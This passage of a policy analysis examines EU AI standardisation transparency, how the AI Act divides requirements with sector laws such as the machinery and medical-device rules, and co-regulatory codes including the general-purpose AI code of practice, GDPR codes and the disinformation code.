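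The Commission also argues that it can't release documents it does not have. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked for minutes and affiliations in May 2025, officials answered that their department did not hold them. Yet five people in the AI Office's compliance unit can log in to JTC 21's folders, and CEN-CENELEC uploads the minutes to the same platform after each meeting, so Commission staff can apparently read them. Corporate Europe Observatory did not ask for a review of the officials' answer, which would have been the next step towards a court case.

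### The Ombudsman's decision

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman instead. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, open up the minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. The Commission already has similar rules for the expert groups that advise it on legislation.

The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September 2025, put 13 questions to the Commission and inspected documents. By the following spring she was satisfied on several points, but not on transparency. In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she pointed out that the *Public.Resource.Org* judgment had not settled whether the public may see minutes, agendas and lists of participants.

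The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. Her *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced the outcome two days later. According to her case summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, meaningfully reviewed standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. But she encouraged it to use the means at its disposal to get the standards bodies to open up their procedures, and made a series of suggestions.

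The finding on review has some value as evidence, because she had asked to see the results of the Commission's interim reviews, which other outsiders can't see. But it rests on a short record, since when she decided, the Commission had cited one standard under the AI Act and the standards that matter most for safety were still drafts. She also had no power over CEN and CENELEC, which are private bodies, so she could only ask the Commission to press them.

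The European Commission had rejected the comparison with expert groups because members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Under that rule, AI providers could not sit on JTC 21, and the committee would lose much of its technical knowledge. This is a good argument against adopting all the expert-group rules, but a weak one against publishing affiliations, since the committee could let a Microsoft engineer draft a clause and still disclose that she works for Microsoft.

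The confidentiality rules seem to leave room for disclosing who takes part. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes the code of conduct as forbidding participants to reveal each other's identity or affiliation. The fuller wording in the Commission's reply applies this ban only when someone uses information that is not in the official minutes, and allows disclosure if the other person consents. CEN-CENELEC could ask every expert for consent when they join. Opening the working documents would be harder, because the internal regulations restrict them to the bodies that cooperate in the work.

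The law on standardisation may also change. The Commission's October 2026 proposal for a new regulation would add transparency and inclusivity requirements and a Chief Standardisation Officer, according to *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026).

### Should a private committee make these choices?

Many critics think that even a better-balanced and more open committee would be the wrong place to decide what is fair. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius warned in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that the real rule-making would happen in standardisation, in private bodies with little experience of fundamental rights. The consumer organisation BEUC, in *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), wanted an independent check on future proposals of this type to ensure they do not delegate lawmaking to standards bodies.

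In its defence, the Commission argues that lawmakers have already set the goals, that the committee only supplies technical means, and that officials check the standards against the law before the standards take effect. It adds that more experts on law and fundamental rights take part in the AI work than in work on other product standards. This is convincing for something like log formats, but much less so for the acceptable level of risk, because the Act gives no level that officials could compare with the committee's choice.

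JTC 21 has mostly left such choices to providers, so the judgement passes from lawmakers to a committee and then to the company that sells the product. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, expected something like this when it concluded that neither the Act nor the standards were likely to resolve the hard legal and political questions.

*Three pathways for standardisation and ethical disclosure by default under the European Union Artificial Intelligence Act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2024) argues that standards bodies lack the democratic legitimacy to settle questions of fairness, and that if they merely follow existing consensus, AI developers end up deciding. It proposes that standards instead require a minimum of testing, documentation and public reporting, and leave the ethical judgement to the people affected locally.

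A standard for CV-sorting tools could require the provider to publish the tool's rates of wrongful rejection for men and women, instead of limiting the gap between them. A union or an equality body could then test the published figures. However, job applicants can't choose which tool an employer uses, so publication would protect them only if somebody with power over the employer read the figures and acted on them. A limit on the gap would protect applicants more directly, but hiring has no sector committee to set one.

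## How the AI Act and sector product laws divide the requirements

Lifts, medical devices and cars, unlike CV-sorting tools, have their own EU safety laws, along with committees and authorities that know the products. A firm that builds AI into one of these products may have to follow the AI Act, the sector law or both, depending on whether the sector law is in Section A or Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 changed which laws are in each section in July 2026. The section determines which legal text an outsider can check the firm against. For AI in machinery, lawmakers have required the Commission to write that text, but it has not yet done so.

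### Section A: two laws, one set of papers

The Medical Devices Regulation (MDR) is in Section A, as are the laws on diagnostic tests, toys, lifts and radio equipment. From August 2028, the maker of software that flags bleeding on brain scans will therefore have to meet both the MDR and Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act. To spare such makers two sets of paperwork, the AI Act lets them merge a good deal:

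- **Article 8(2), testing and documents:** the maker may fit the AI Act's tests, reports and documentation into the files and procedures it already has under the sector law.
- **Article 9(10), risk management:** it may handle AI risks in the risk management process that other EU law already requires.
- **Article 17(3), quality management:** it may add the AI Act's procedures to its existing quality management system.
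- **Article 43(3), assessment:** whoever assesses the product under the sector law checks the AI requirements in the same procedure.

Merging reduces the number of files but not the number of duties, because the product still has to comply fully with both laws.

The Medical Device Coordination Group of national authorities (MDCG, 2025) and the Artificial Intelligence Board, its counterpart for the AI Act, wrote non-binding guidance on how the Act applies to medical devices. The guidance, MDCG 2025-6, is a set of questions and answers that links the Act to the risk classes of device law. An AI system that is a device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk when the device must be assessed by a notified body. Under the MDR, this includes all devices above the lowest class and some in the lowest class, such as sterile ones.

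The AI Act's product-law route to high-risk status does not cover devices that a hospital makes for its own patients under the MDR's in-house exemption. A hospital that wrote its own brain-scan program would therefore not have to follow Articles 9 to 15 under this route, even though the program might miss as many bleeds as a commercial one.

The guidance also lacks detail where makers most need it. MDCG has postponed explaining how the AI Act's data rules apply to devices until the Commission has issued general guidelines for all sectors.

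The European Union's 2026 amending regulation requires the Commission to publish guidelines on Articles 8(2), 9(10) and 17(3) of the AI Act by 1 August 2027. The Commission must also request joint standards for the AI Act and a sector law, but these standards have no fixed date. According to a recital, they should build on standards that the Commission has already cited under each law.

On the AI Act's side, the only standard currently available to build on is EN 18286. A committee could begin combining it now with ISO 13485, its counterpart for medical devices. No cited AI standard covers accuracy, the requirement that matters most for the brain-scan software.

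### Section B: requirements that the Commission has to carry over

Section B lists the laws on aircraft, cars, motorcycles, tractors, trains, ship equipment and now machinery. Only a few parts of the AI Act apply directly to AI in these products, mainly the rule for classifying systems, a rule on real-world testing, and the articles that amend the sector laws.

For most of Section B, the Commission has only a weak duty to carry Articles 8 to 15 into each sector's rules. When it adopts rules on AI safety components in aviation, the AI Act's requirements "shall be taken into account". The Commission could consider the requirement on human oversight, decide that it does not suit an engine controller, and leave it out. The 2026 regulation extended this duty to more of the Commission's rule-making powers in aviation, but set no deadline. A recital states only that Section B laws will incorporate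 the requirements "in due course". Similar duties for cars, trains and ships have applied since 27 July 2026, also without a deadline.

Lawmakers limited the AI Act's direct role in aviation and vehicles because authorities there already approve designs before sale and have their own ways of testing them. The recital on aviation states that the AI requirements should not interfere with the existing system. If the authorities' tests are good, passengers may be no less safe. But an outsider who wants to know whether the AI Act's requirements were applied to a particular aircraft has to compare the aviation rules with the Act article by article.

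In the meantime, the 2026 regulation lets member states allow firms to test Section B systems in real conditions to find out whether the systems meet Articles 8 to 15. A member state must first adopt a framework for the tests and notify the Commission of it.

### How machinery changed sections

The Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not change the two lists in Annex I. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the negotiating position it adopted on 26 March, would have moved all 12 kinds of product in Section A, from toys to cableways, to Section B. Parliament argued that two parallel laws could raise costs and create legal uncertainty without adding protection for health, safety or fundamental rights.

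Parliament tried to avoid a gap. Its text would have made Articles 8 to 15 count as essential requirements of each sector law, so a toymaker would have had to meet them as part of toy law. But it would also have barred the Commission from going beyond the AI Act when writing detailed rules for a sector. That would have made it harder for sectors to set numerical requirements, because a company could have argued that a sensitivity of 90% goes beyond an "appropriate" level of accuracy.

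The member states in the Council initially resisted moving everything out of Section A, according to the British trade association techUK. But Germany wanted machinery moved, and the news agency Agence Europe called this demand one of the main sticking points in the talks. The dispute over sector rules delayed the agreement for a time, according to the law-firm blog Inside Privacy. In early May 2026 the negotiators reached a compromise that moved only machinery. For the products that stayed in Section A, they added Article 2(13), which lets the Commission switch off AI Act requirements that a sector law already covers.

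*Digital Omnibus on AI*, by KAN, a German body that deals with workplace safety in standards, describes the machinery amendment as presented at short notice. The Commission had not done a separate impact assessment even for its own proposal, so lawmakers changed how the AI Act applies to machinery without an official estimate of the effect on safety.

A factory press might use a camera and an AI system to stop when a hand comes too close. The Commission must now add requirements for such systems to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. It adopts these requirements itself through delegated acts, which take effect unless Parliament or the Council objects, in this case within two months.

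The Commission's duty for machinery is much firmer than its duty for aviation. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028 and give a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. They must also reflect the relevant parts of Articles 8 to 15 and of the articles on quality management, log-keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. If the Commission left out human oversight for machinery, a critic could cite the clause it had breached.

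Article 26, which covers organisations that use high-risk systems, is missing from the list. It would have required the factory to assign competent people to oversee the system and, as an employer, to inform workers before using it. Workplace safety law still applies to the factory, but these AI Act duties no longer protect its workers. The duties would not have fitted well in the Machinery Regulation, because product law mainly addresses makers.

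If the Commission is late, Articles 9 to 15 would not bind the press's maker, and the Machinery Regulation would not yet contain equivalent requirements. The regulation's general safety requirements would still apply, as would its rule that a notified body must check certain safety components that learn from data.

Until machinery has its own AI standards, a maker that follows the AI Act's standards will get the presumption of conformity under the Machinery Regulation. JTC 21's general drafts will therefore probably shape AI in machinery too at first, even though lawmakers moved machinery so that its rules would fit the sector.

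### A narrower "safety component"

The 2026 regulation also reduced the number of AI systems that count as high-risk under the Annex I route. An AI system inside a product can now qualify as a safety component only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Convenience features can qualify only if their failure would endanger people or property.

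The provider determines the intended purpose, so an inspector will find it in the provider's own documents. Device law has a similar weakness because it rests entirely on the purpose the manufacturer declares (Manis 2026, *Dispositivi medici che utilizzano l’intelligenza artificiale*). The danger test is easier to check from outside. A provider might describe the software that sets a robot arm's speed as a tool for raising output. But if an engineer can show that a fault makes the arm move too fast for its emergency stop, the software is a safety component whatever the provider calls it.

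Parliament wanted to exempt convenience features unless their failure would "directly" create a risk, but lawmakers dropped "directly" from the final text. For example, a warehouse robot's route planner might fail and leave the robot blocking a fire exit. Under Parliament's wording, the robot's maker would have had a good argument that the planner was exempt, because the robot hurts nobody directly.

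Under the regulation, AI is also no longer high-risk on this route if the product containing it needs a notified body only because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as interference with radio signals. That seems sensible, since checking a product's radio signal has little to do with whether its software could injure someone.

### What would count as "equivalent protection"?

Article 2(13) applies only to products in Section A. It allows the Commission to limit specific requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 for specific products, on two conditions. The sector law must set requirements with "an equivalent or higher level of protection", and the limit must not reduce the AI Act's overall protection.

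The Commission must adopt the delegated acts by 2 August 2027. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object and can extend that period by another three. If all three institutions use their full time, makers may not know which duties they still have until February 2028, six months before the rules apply to them.

The regulation does not define "equivalent". To help show what the word could mean, the table compares Article 10 of the AI Act, on data and bias, with device law on clinical evidence, as described by MDCG. Clinical evidence is the maker's proof from patient data that a device is safe and works as claimed.

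| Duty under Article 10 | Nearest duty in device law | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|
| The test data represent the people the system is meant for | The clinical evaluation uses reliable data, from well-designed studies, that represent the intended use | Yes, and possibly stronger |
| The training data are representative and as free of errors as possible | No explicit duty, although the maker has to validate the design | No |
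| The provider controls how it collects, labels and cleans the data | The maker documents how it verified and validated the design | In part |
| The provider looks for biases that could harm health or safety | The device performs consistently across the intended patients | Mostly, if the maker reports results for each group |
| The provider looks for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination | None | No |

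A device maker could object that the training data do not matter if the software works well on patients. This objection is strong because if the brain-scan software catches 190 of 200 bleeds in a fair test, patients gain little from knowing who labelled the training scans.

But the objection holds only for groups large enough to test. Suppose 2% of patients have a metal clip in the skull from an earlier operation, which distorts the scan. A test with 200 bleeds would include about four of these patients. Even if the software caught all four, the 95% interval for its detection rate would start at 51%, using the formula from the brain-scan example. For such patients, the best available evidence may be whether the training data included enough scans like theirs.

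Discrimination is a clearer gap in device law. An app that judges photos of moles might give no result for 5% of photos of light skin and 30% of photos of dark skin, but be right equally often for both when it does give a result. A clinical evaluation that counted only the results would find no difference between the two groups. A careful notified body would count the missing answers too, but device law contains no duty on discrimination for it to rely on if the maker refuses to fix the problem.

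MDCG expects makers to represent patients' age, sex, ethnicity and medical condition in both training and test data. But this is guidance, and only requirements in the sector law itself count under Article 2(13). MDCG also concedes that the device regulations "do not explicitly address risks specific to AI systems".

For devices, the Commission could reasonably limit the duty on test data and perhaps the duty to search for biases that harm health. It would struggle to justify limiting the duties on training data, and it has no basis for limiting the duty on discrimination. Device law has to match the AI Act on more than health, even though the "or" in the condition's phrase "health, safety or fundamental rights" could be read to mean that health is enough. If device law matched the Act only on health, the limit would lower the Act's overall protection, which the second condition forbids.

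The Commission has to specify which requirements it limits, for which systems and on what conditions, but the regulation does not require it to publish a comparison like the one above. Without one, outsiders could see that the Commission considered two duties equivalent but not why, and they would have little basis for asking Parliament to object.

### Finance and the other sectors compared

Annex I does not cover finance, because financial services such as loans do not carry a CE marking. Annex III lists credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance as high-risk uses, so Articles 9 to 15 will apply to them directly from 2 December 2027. A bank that follows the financial rules on internal governance automatically meets Article 17, except for the parts on risk management, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. The bank's usual supervisor normally also enforces the AI Act.

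The European Banking Authority, which coordinates bank supervision in the EU, compared the AI Act with banking and payments law in 2025 and found no significant contradictions. EIOPA, its counterpart for insurance, issued an opinion the same year on how insurers should govern AI that is not high-risk.

The banking result means that a bank can follow both sets of rules, but not that banking law protects loan applicants as well as the AI Act does. Supervisors check credit models largely to make sure that banks do not lose too much money. A model can predict defaults well and still turn down reliable borrowers from one group more often than from another.

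| Sector | Who turns the requirements into rules | Instrument | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices (Section A) | JTC 21, MDCG and the Commission | Standards, guidance, delegated acts under Article 2(13) | Guidance since 2025; delegated acts due by August 2027; a pending law could move devices to Section B |
| Machinery (Section B) | The Commission | Delegated acts that amend the Machinery Regulation | Must apply by August 2028 |
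| Aviation (Section B) | The Commission, with the EU's aviation safety agency | Delegated and implementing acts | Duty to take the AI Act into account in force; no deadline |
| Vehicles (Section B) | The Commission | Type-approval rules | Duty to take the AI Act into account in force; no deadline |
| Finance (Annex III) | JTC 21, with financial supervisors for internal governance | Standards and supervisory guidance | Banking comparison done; Articles 9 to 15 apply from December 2027 |

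Devices have the most guidance, but their position is the least certain because the section they belong to could still change. The AI Act sets no deadline for the aviation and vehicle rules, so outsiders have no date after which they can complain that the rules are missing.

### One law or two?

Industry groups want the AI rules for regulated products to appear only in the sector laws. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, reports that several business organisations warned lawmakers in March 2026 about overlapping and possibly conflicting duties. After the May agreement, the industry association DIGITALEUROPE welcomed the change for machinery in *AI omnibus* (2026) and put the saving for a typical small or medium-sized firm at up to €600,000 in the first year. The Commission's impact assessment for the original AI Act had estimated a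 maximum cost of €10,000 per company, but the Commission has since accepted that several of its estimates were too low. The two figures are too far apart for either to be a good guide.

Article 43(3) already puts the AI requirements into the sector's own conformity assessment, so a machinery maker would not have faced two full procedures under Section A, although DIGITALEUROPE describes the saving as the end of a double assessment. The maker would have had to do extra work on data, logs and oversight, and much of that work will return when the delegated acts apply in 2028. The saving can only be large if firms would have done the same work twice, or if the new machinery rules require less than the AI Act.

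The industry's case is better for medical devices. The Council of the EU's progress report *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (June 2026) noted that supply shortages and withdrawals of critical devices had followed the current device laws, and that the EU had extended the transitional periods several times. If further duties lead makers to withdraw more products, some patients will go without them. That is a good reason to put all the duties for a device into one law, but a much weaker reason to drop the duties that only the AI Act contains.

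Consumer and rights groups mostly opposed the 2026 changes for reasons other than sector laws. According to Niestadt, BEUC objected to the delay and the weaker registration rules, while civil society groups and trade unions had asked lawmakers not to reopen the AI Act at all. The Standing Committee of European Doctors raised the problem of sector laws more directly and warned that revising laws such as the MDR could make the AI Act's safeguards for high-risk systems inapplicable.

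The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (2025), published on 16 December, had already set out such a revision. It would simplify the two device regulations and move both from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. The May 2026 agreement on the AI Act left them in Section A, and the law firm Gleiss Lutz concluded that the move would not happen. But the revision of the device laws is a separate legislative proposal, and the June progress report still recorded support for the move from several governments. Some of them also wanted powers to set AI requirements specifically for devices.

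The German Medical Association (2026) asked lawmakers in July to delete the move or, failing that, to write Articles 8 to 15 and Article 26 of the AI Act into the MDR. In September the TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies, warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that the device reform could also take devices out of the AI Act. Its members have a financial interest in keeping the requirements because they earn money from testing, but the warning matches what the Commission proposed.

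The EU's health ministers have since agreed on a common position on the Commission's proposal to revise the MDR and IVDR, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU-Staaten einigen sich auf gemeinsame Position*. Parliament's public health committee has approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's text, as RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports. The full Parliament is due to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

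If the move to Section B survives, much will depend on how medical device law adopts the AI requirements. Under the December 2025 proposal, as Gleiss Lutz describes it, the Commission would only have to take them into account when it adopts rules for devices. This is the weak wording used for aviation. It lacks the deadline, list of articles and required level of protection that lawmakers set for machinery, so the law would guarantee the requirements less firmly for AI in medical devices than for AI in machinery. Article 2(13) would also stop applying to devices, so the Commission's comparison of device law with the AI Act, due in August 2027, could be out of date soon after it appears.

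## Codes of conduct and codes of practice

No sector law covers the large general-purpose models behind assistants such as ChatGPT, and the Commission has not yet cited a harmonised standard for them. The AI Act relies instead on a code of practice, which a company may sign or refuse. The EU has longer experience with codes on data protection and online disinformation. An older theory also addresses when rules written by industry can work.

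### Enforced self-regulation

The theory comes from the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite. *Enforced Self-Regulation* (Braithwaite, 1982) starts from the fact that governments can never afford enough inspectors, while industry can inspect itself more often and more thoroughly. In 1968 the American association of securities dealers inspected 45% of its members, while a year later the government regulator inspected only 5.5% of the dealers outside the association.

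At an Australian drug factory owned by an American company, the health department sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew when to expect the visit. The parent company sent three inspectors twice a year, unannounced, for more than a week. Company inspectors could also use methods that were illegal for officials. One quality manager suspected that laboratory staff were recording weak samples as full strength, so he secretly gave them samples he knew were weak, to see whether anyone noticed.

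But a company that can regulate itself well may still not want to, particularly when doing so costs money. Braithwaite therefore divided the work between company and state:

1. The government compels each company to write rules for its own circumstances.
2. A regulator approves the rules or sends them back if they are too weak, and citizens' groups can comment. The rules must meet a minimum set by the legislature, which could be a target such as halving deaths in coal mines by a certain year.
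3. An independent compliance group inside the company enforces the rules, and government inspectors check that the group is independent and tough. If managers overrule the group, its director must tell the regulator, and commits a crime by keeping quiet.
4. Breaking the approved rules is punishable by law, even though the company wrote them.

Braithwaite conceded several weaknesses. Regulators would have far more rules to approve, and companies might write their rules to evade the spirit of the law. Business might gain more influence over its regulator, and nobody could fully guarantee that a compliance group paid by the company would be independent. Firms too small to afford such a group would still need ordinary government inspection. Public comment also takes time. In 1973 the American nuclear regulator took six months on average to approve a construction permit when only the applicant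 took part, and 29 months when an outside party had full standing.

Ayres and Braithwaite revised the model in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They proposed giving a public interest group the same information and right to sue as the regulator, and a seat at the negotiations, to prevent the regulator from becoming too close to the industry. They also distinguished rules for one company from codes written by a whole industry, which they called co-regulation. Most of the EU's codes are industry-wide, but the same questions apply.

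### Three kinds of code in the AI Act

The AI Act provides for codes in three places, and they differ in what a public authority does with them.

| Code | Who it is for | Role of public authorities | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codes of conduct (Article 95) | Mainly providers and users of AI that is not high-risk | Encourage them | None |
| Code of practice for general-purpose models (Article 56) | Providers of those models | The Commission and the AI Board assess whether it is adequate | A provider can rely on it to show compliance |
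| Code on marking AI content (Article 50) | Providers of generative AI, and users who publish deepfakes or certain texts | The Commission assesses whether it is adequate | Limited, with no presumption of conformity |

Under Article 95, a company or trade association can promise to apply some of the high-risk requirements to a system that the law exempts from them, such as a tool that recommends films. No authority has to approve the promise or check whether the company keeps it. Braithwaite would have called this voluntary self-regulation, which he thought companies would ignore once it became expensive.

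The Article 50 code covers the duties to mark AI-generated images, sound, video and text so that software can detect them, and to label deepfakes. These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, but providers with systems already on the market had until 2 December to mark their output. If the Commission finds the code inadequate, it can adopt its own common rules. An outsider could easily check some of the code's clauses. For example, a journalist could generate 100 images with a company's tool, crop them, and count how many the detector still recognises.

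The code for general-purpose models is the most developed. Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote it over nine months, with comments from companies and civil society, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, while its chapter on safety and security is only for providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced ones. The experts who led the work on that chapter assumed it would cover 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

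That chapter requires every signatory to examine four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over AI, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes a drafting dispute over whether the code should give fundamental rights the same weight. The final text hardly mentions these rights, except to a limited extent under manipulation.

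### What a signatory gains

The code does not give signatories a presumption of conformity, although the same paper and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) say it does. Recital 41 of the European Union's amending regulation states that the codes on general-purpose models and on marking "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The recital only explains the law, but the Act's articles support this reading, since they let providers rely on a code and reserve the presumption for harmonised standards.

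*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) is right about this, but goes further and concludes that the code "cannot discharge a duty". That is true if it means that signing the code is not enough, but a company that follows the code can still use its compliance as evidence that it has met its duties.

Suppose the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, suspects that a company did too little testing of whether its model could help with biological weapons. If the company had followed a harmonised standard, the burden of proof would be on the AI Office. If it had followed the code of practice, it could offer this as evidence, but the AI Office could weigh it against other evidence and ask for more. According to the code itself, reproduced in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), adherence is not "conclusive evidence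 of compliance".

In practice the difference may be small. The Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that the code is adequate for showing compliance, so the Commission would find it awkward to fine a company that followed it.

On its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission promises companies that sign the code less paperwork and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance in other ways. Signatories can also join a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that works on applying the code consistently, so they help interpret the rules they have signed.

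The Commission also takes commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine, which *The AI Act's GPAI Code* treats as unusual. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) set out.

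### Who signed

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and the French company Mistral AI. The Commission's page gives no reason for the fall. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show that it complies on transparency and copyright in some other way.

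Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not on the list of signatories either.

A company that refuses to sign the code is still bound by the Act and has to assess and reduce systemic risks if its models are advanced enough. The Commission has warned that companies outside the code may get more requests for information. But the AI Office has to judge each such company's method without a common text to compare it with.

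### Measure 8.1, from text to evidence

Measure 8.1 of the safety chapter requires signatories to assign four responsibilities for systemic risk within the company. A signatory that meets the conditions in the table is presumed to have done so properly. This presumption applies only to compliance with the code, not to compliance with the AI Act. The table's last column gives examples of evidence an inspector could ask for.

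| Responsibility | Condition | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the supervisory board, or another suitable independent body, oversees risk management | The committee's mandate and minutes |
| Ownership | The executives who run research or products also manage the risks these create, and assign parts of the task to managers below them | Job descriptions, lists of delegated tasks |
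| Support and monitoring | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors risk management and does not also run research or products | The officer's contract and reporting line |
| Assurance | Someone such as the head of internal audit reports to the supervisory board on whether risk management is adequate | Audit plans and reports |

The conditions are looser for small and mid-sized companies. For example, a single board member can take on the oversight.

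In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret these clauses. It identifies Measure 8.1 as most in need of clarification, compares it with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and provides a detailed checklist. A checklist suits this measure because much of it can be assessed with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the chief risk officer also runs a research team. But the checklist is a recommendation, so a signatory that fails an item has not necessarily broken the code.

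Some conditions are hard to reduce to a checklist. The measure requires the company's internal assurance activities to be "appropriate", which the code defines as suitable and necessary for their purpose, whether through best practices or other methods. It defines best practice as whatever is accepted among the providers of the most advanced models. An inspector who finds an audit too limited may therefore have to show that other companies do better, and will find little in the code to cite if all their audits are just as limited. The chapter's frequent demand for the "state of the art" raises a similar problem. *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (Eder, Oueslati and colleagues, 2026) examines what that demand requires of signatories in practice.

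The public sees much less than the AI Office. Each signatory's safety and security framework must describe how the signatory manages systemic risk, including how it has allocated responsibilities. The AI Office gets access to the framework and can ask for records of key decisions. The public gets a summary only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

Researchers have still used what companies publish. Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, collected passages from companies' public documents that matched each safety measure in the code's third draft. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) has criteria close to Measure 8.1, including an executive risk officer with sufficient resources, an internal audit function and a board committee on risk. These studies can show that a company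 has promised to have a risk officer, but not whether anybody listens to the officer.

Suppose tests suggest that a new model could help an amateur grow a dangerous pathogen. The chief risk officer wants to delay the release by three months, but the chief executive releases the model the following week. The company has not broken Measure 8.1, because the committee, the executives, the risk officer and the auditor are all in place. It may have broken another commitment, to proceed only if the risks are acceptable, but the company itself wrote the criteria for acceptable risk.

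Under Braithwaite's proposal, the compliance director would have had to report this decision to the regulator. Under Measure 8.1, the assurance goes to the company's supervisory board or a similar body, which Braithwaite listed among the weaker options. The AI Office could learn of the disagreement from the records if it asked for them and the company had treated the risk officer's objection as part of a key decision.

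Other parts of the safety chapter are easier to check. For instance, a signatory that becomes aware its model was involved in a death must report this within 10 days. The limit is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. An inspector can see whether the signatory met the deadline by comparing the date of the report with internal emails.

### Data protection codes

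The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives codes a firmer structure. Under Articles 40 and 41, a trade association can write a code for its industry and submit it to the national data protection authority, which approves the code if it provides enough safeguards. If the code covers activities in several countries, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together, gives an opinion before the authority decides.

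A member of an approved code can use its membership as evidence that it complies with the GDPR, and the authority takes membership into account when setting a fine. As with the general-purpose code, membership is not conclusive proof of compliance.

The register on the EDPB's *Codes of conduct* page has 39 entries, but some are national requirements for accrediting the bodies that monitor codes. At least 12 entries are codes and at least seven are accreditation requirements, so there are between 12 and 32 approved codes. Even 32 would be few for a law that covers nearly every organisation in the EU. Two of the codes are for cloud computing across Europe, and the EDPB also gave an opinion in 2024 on one for companies that run clinical research. Most of the others are national and narrow, such as those for Belgian notaries and for Austrian electricity networks that read smart meters.

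An accredited monitoring body checks whether members keep to the code. It must show the authority that it is independent and knows the field, and it must have procedures for assessing members and handling complaints. SCOPE Europe, itself a monitoring body, writes in *5th Anniversary GDPR Developing Codes of Conduct and Monitoring at scale* (2023) that the body must also set up a monitoring framework for each code.

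If a member breaks the code, the monitoring body must take action, which can include suspending or excluding the member, and must inform the authority. The authority can withdraw the body's accreditation, or fine it up to €10 million or 2% of its turnover for failing to act. Neither Article 56 of the AI Act nor the general-purpose code creates a comparable monitor.

Many of the monitoring bodies are certification or consulting firms. The auditor KPMG monitors a Polish code for hospitals, according to the EDPB, and a subsidiary of Austria's standards institute monitors several Austrian codes. The authorities accredited three bodies to monitor one of the cloud codes: EY CertifyPoint, Bureau Veritas Italia and France's national testing laboratory. If members can choose among them, a strict monitor may lose customers to a lenient one.

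The register lists SCOPE Europe as both the owner and the monitoring body of the other cloud code. SCOPE Europe's page *EU Cloud Code of Conduct* describes the monitoring as independent. The EDPB allows a code's owner to provide the monitoring if the two functions are sufficiently separate. Braithwaite worried about this situation, although here a public authority has at least examined the separation in advance.

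Outsiders can't easily tell how strict the monitors are. The register names each code's owner and monitoring body but does not list sanctions, and the GDPR only requires the monitoring body to report these to the authority. Publishing the number of complaints, suspensions and exclusions for each code would take little work. Without those figures, a code with no exclusions could have either excellent members or a monitor that never checks them.

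### The disinformation code

Facebook, Google, Twitter and several advertising associations signed the EU's first code of practice on disinformation in 2018. Among other things, they promised to close fake accounts and make political advertising more transparent. They reported on their own progress, and no authority could punish them for breaking a promise.

The Commission assessed the code in September 2020 and found that the platforms had applied it incompletely and differently across countries, that key terms lacked common definitions, and that the reports did not contain the data needed to judge whether the measures worked. A platform could report how many accounts it had removed, but not how many fake accounts remained. The European Court of Auditors concluded in 2021 that the code had failed to hold the platforms accountable.

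The Commission responded by pushing for a stronger code, which 34 organisations signed in June 2022. The new code had 44 commitments, more detailed reporting and indicators for measuring results. The Commission also wanted the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, to back the code, because under a purely voluntary code the Commission had no way to deal with a company that reported badly or left. Twitter, now X, withdrew from the code in May 2023.

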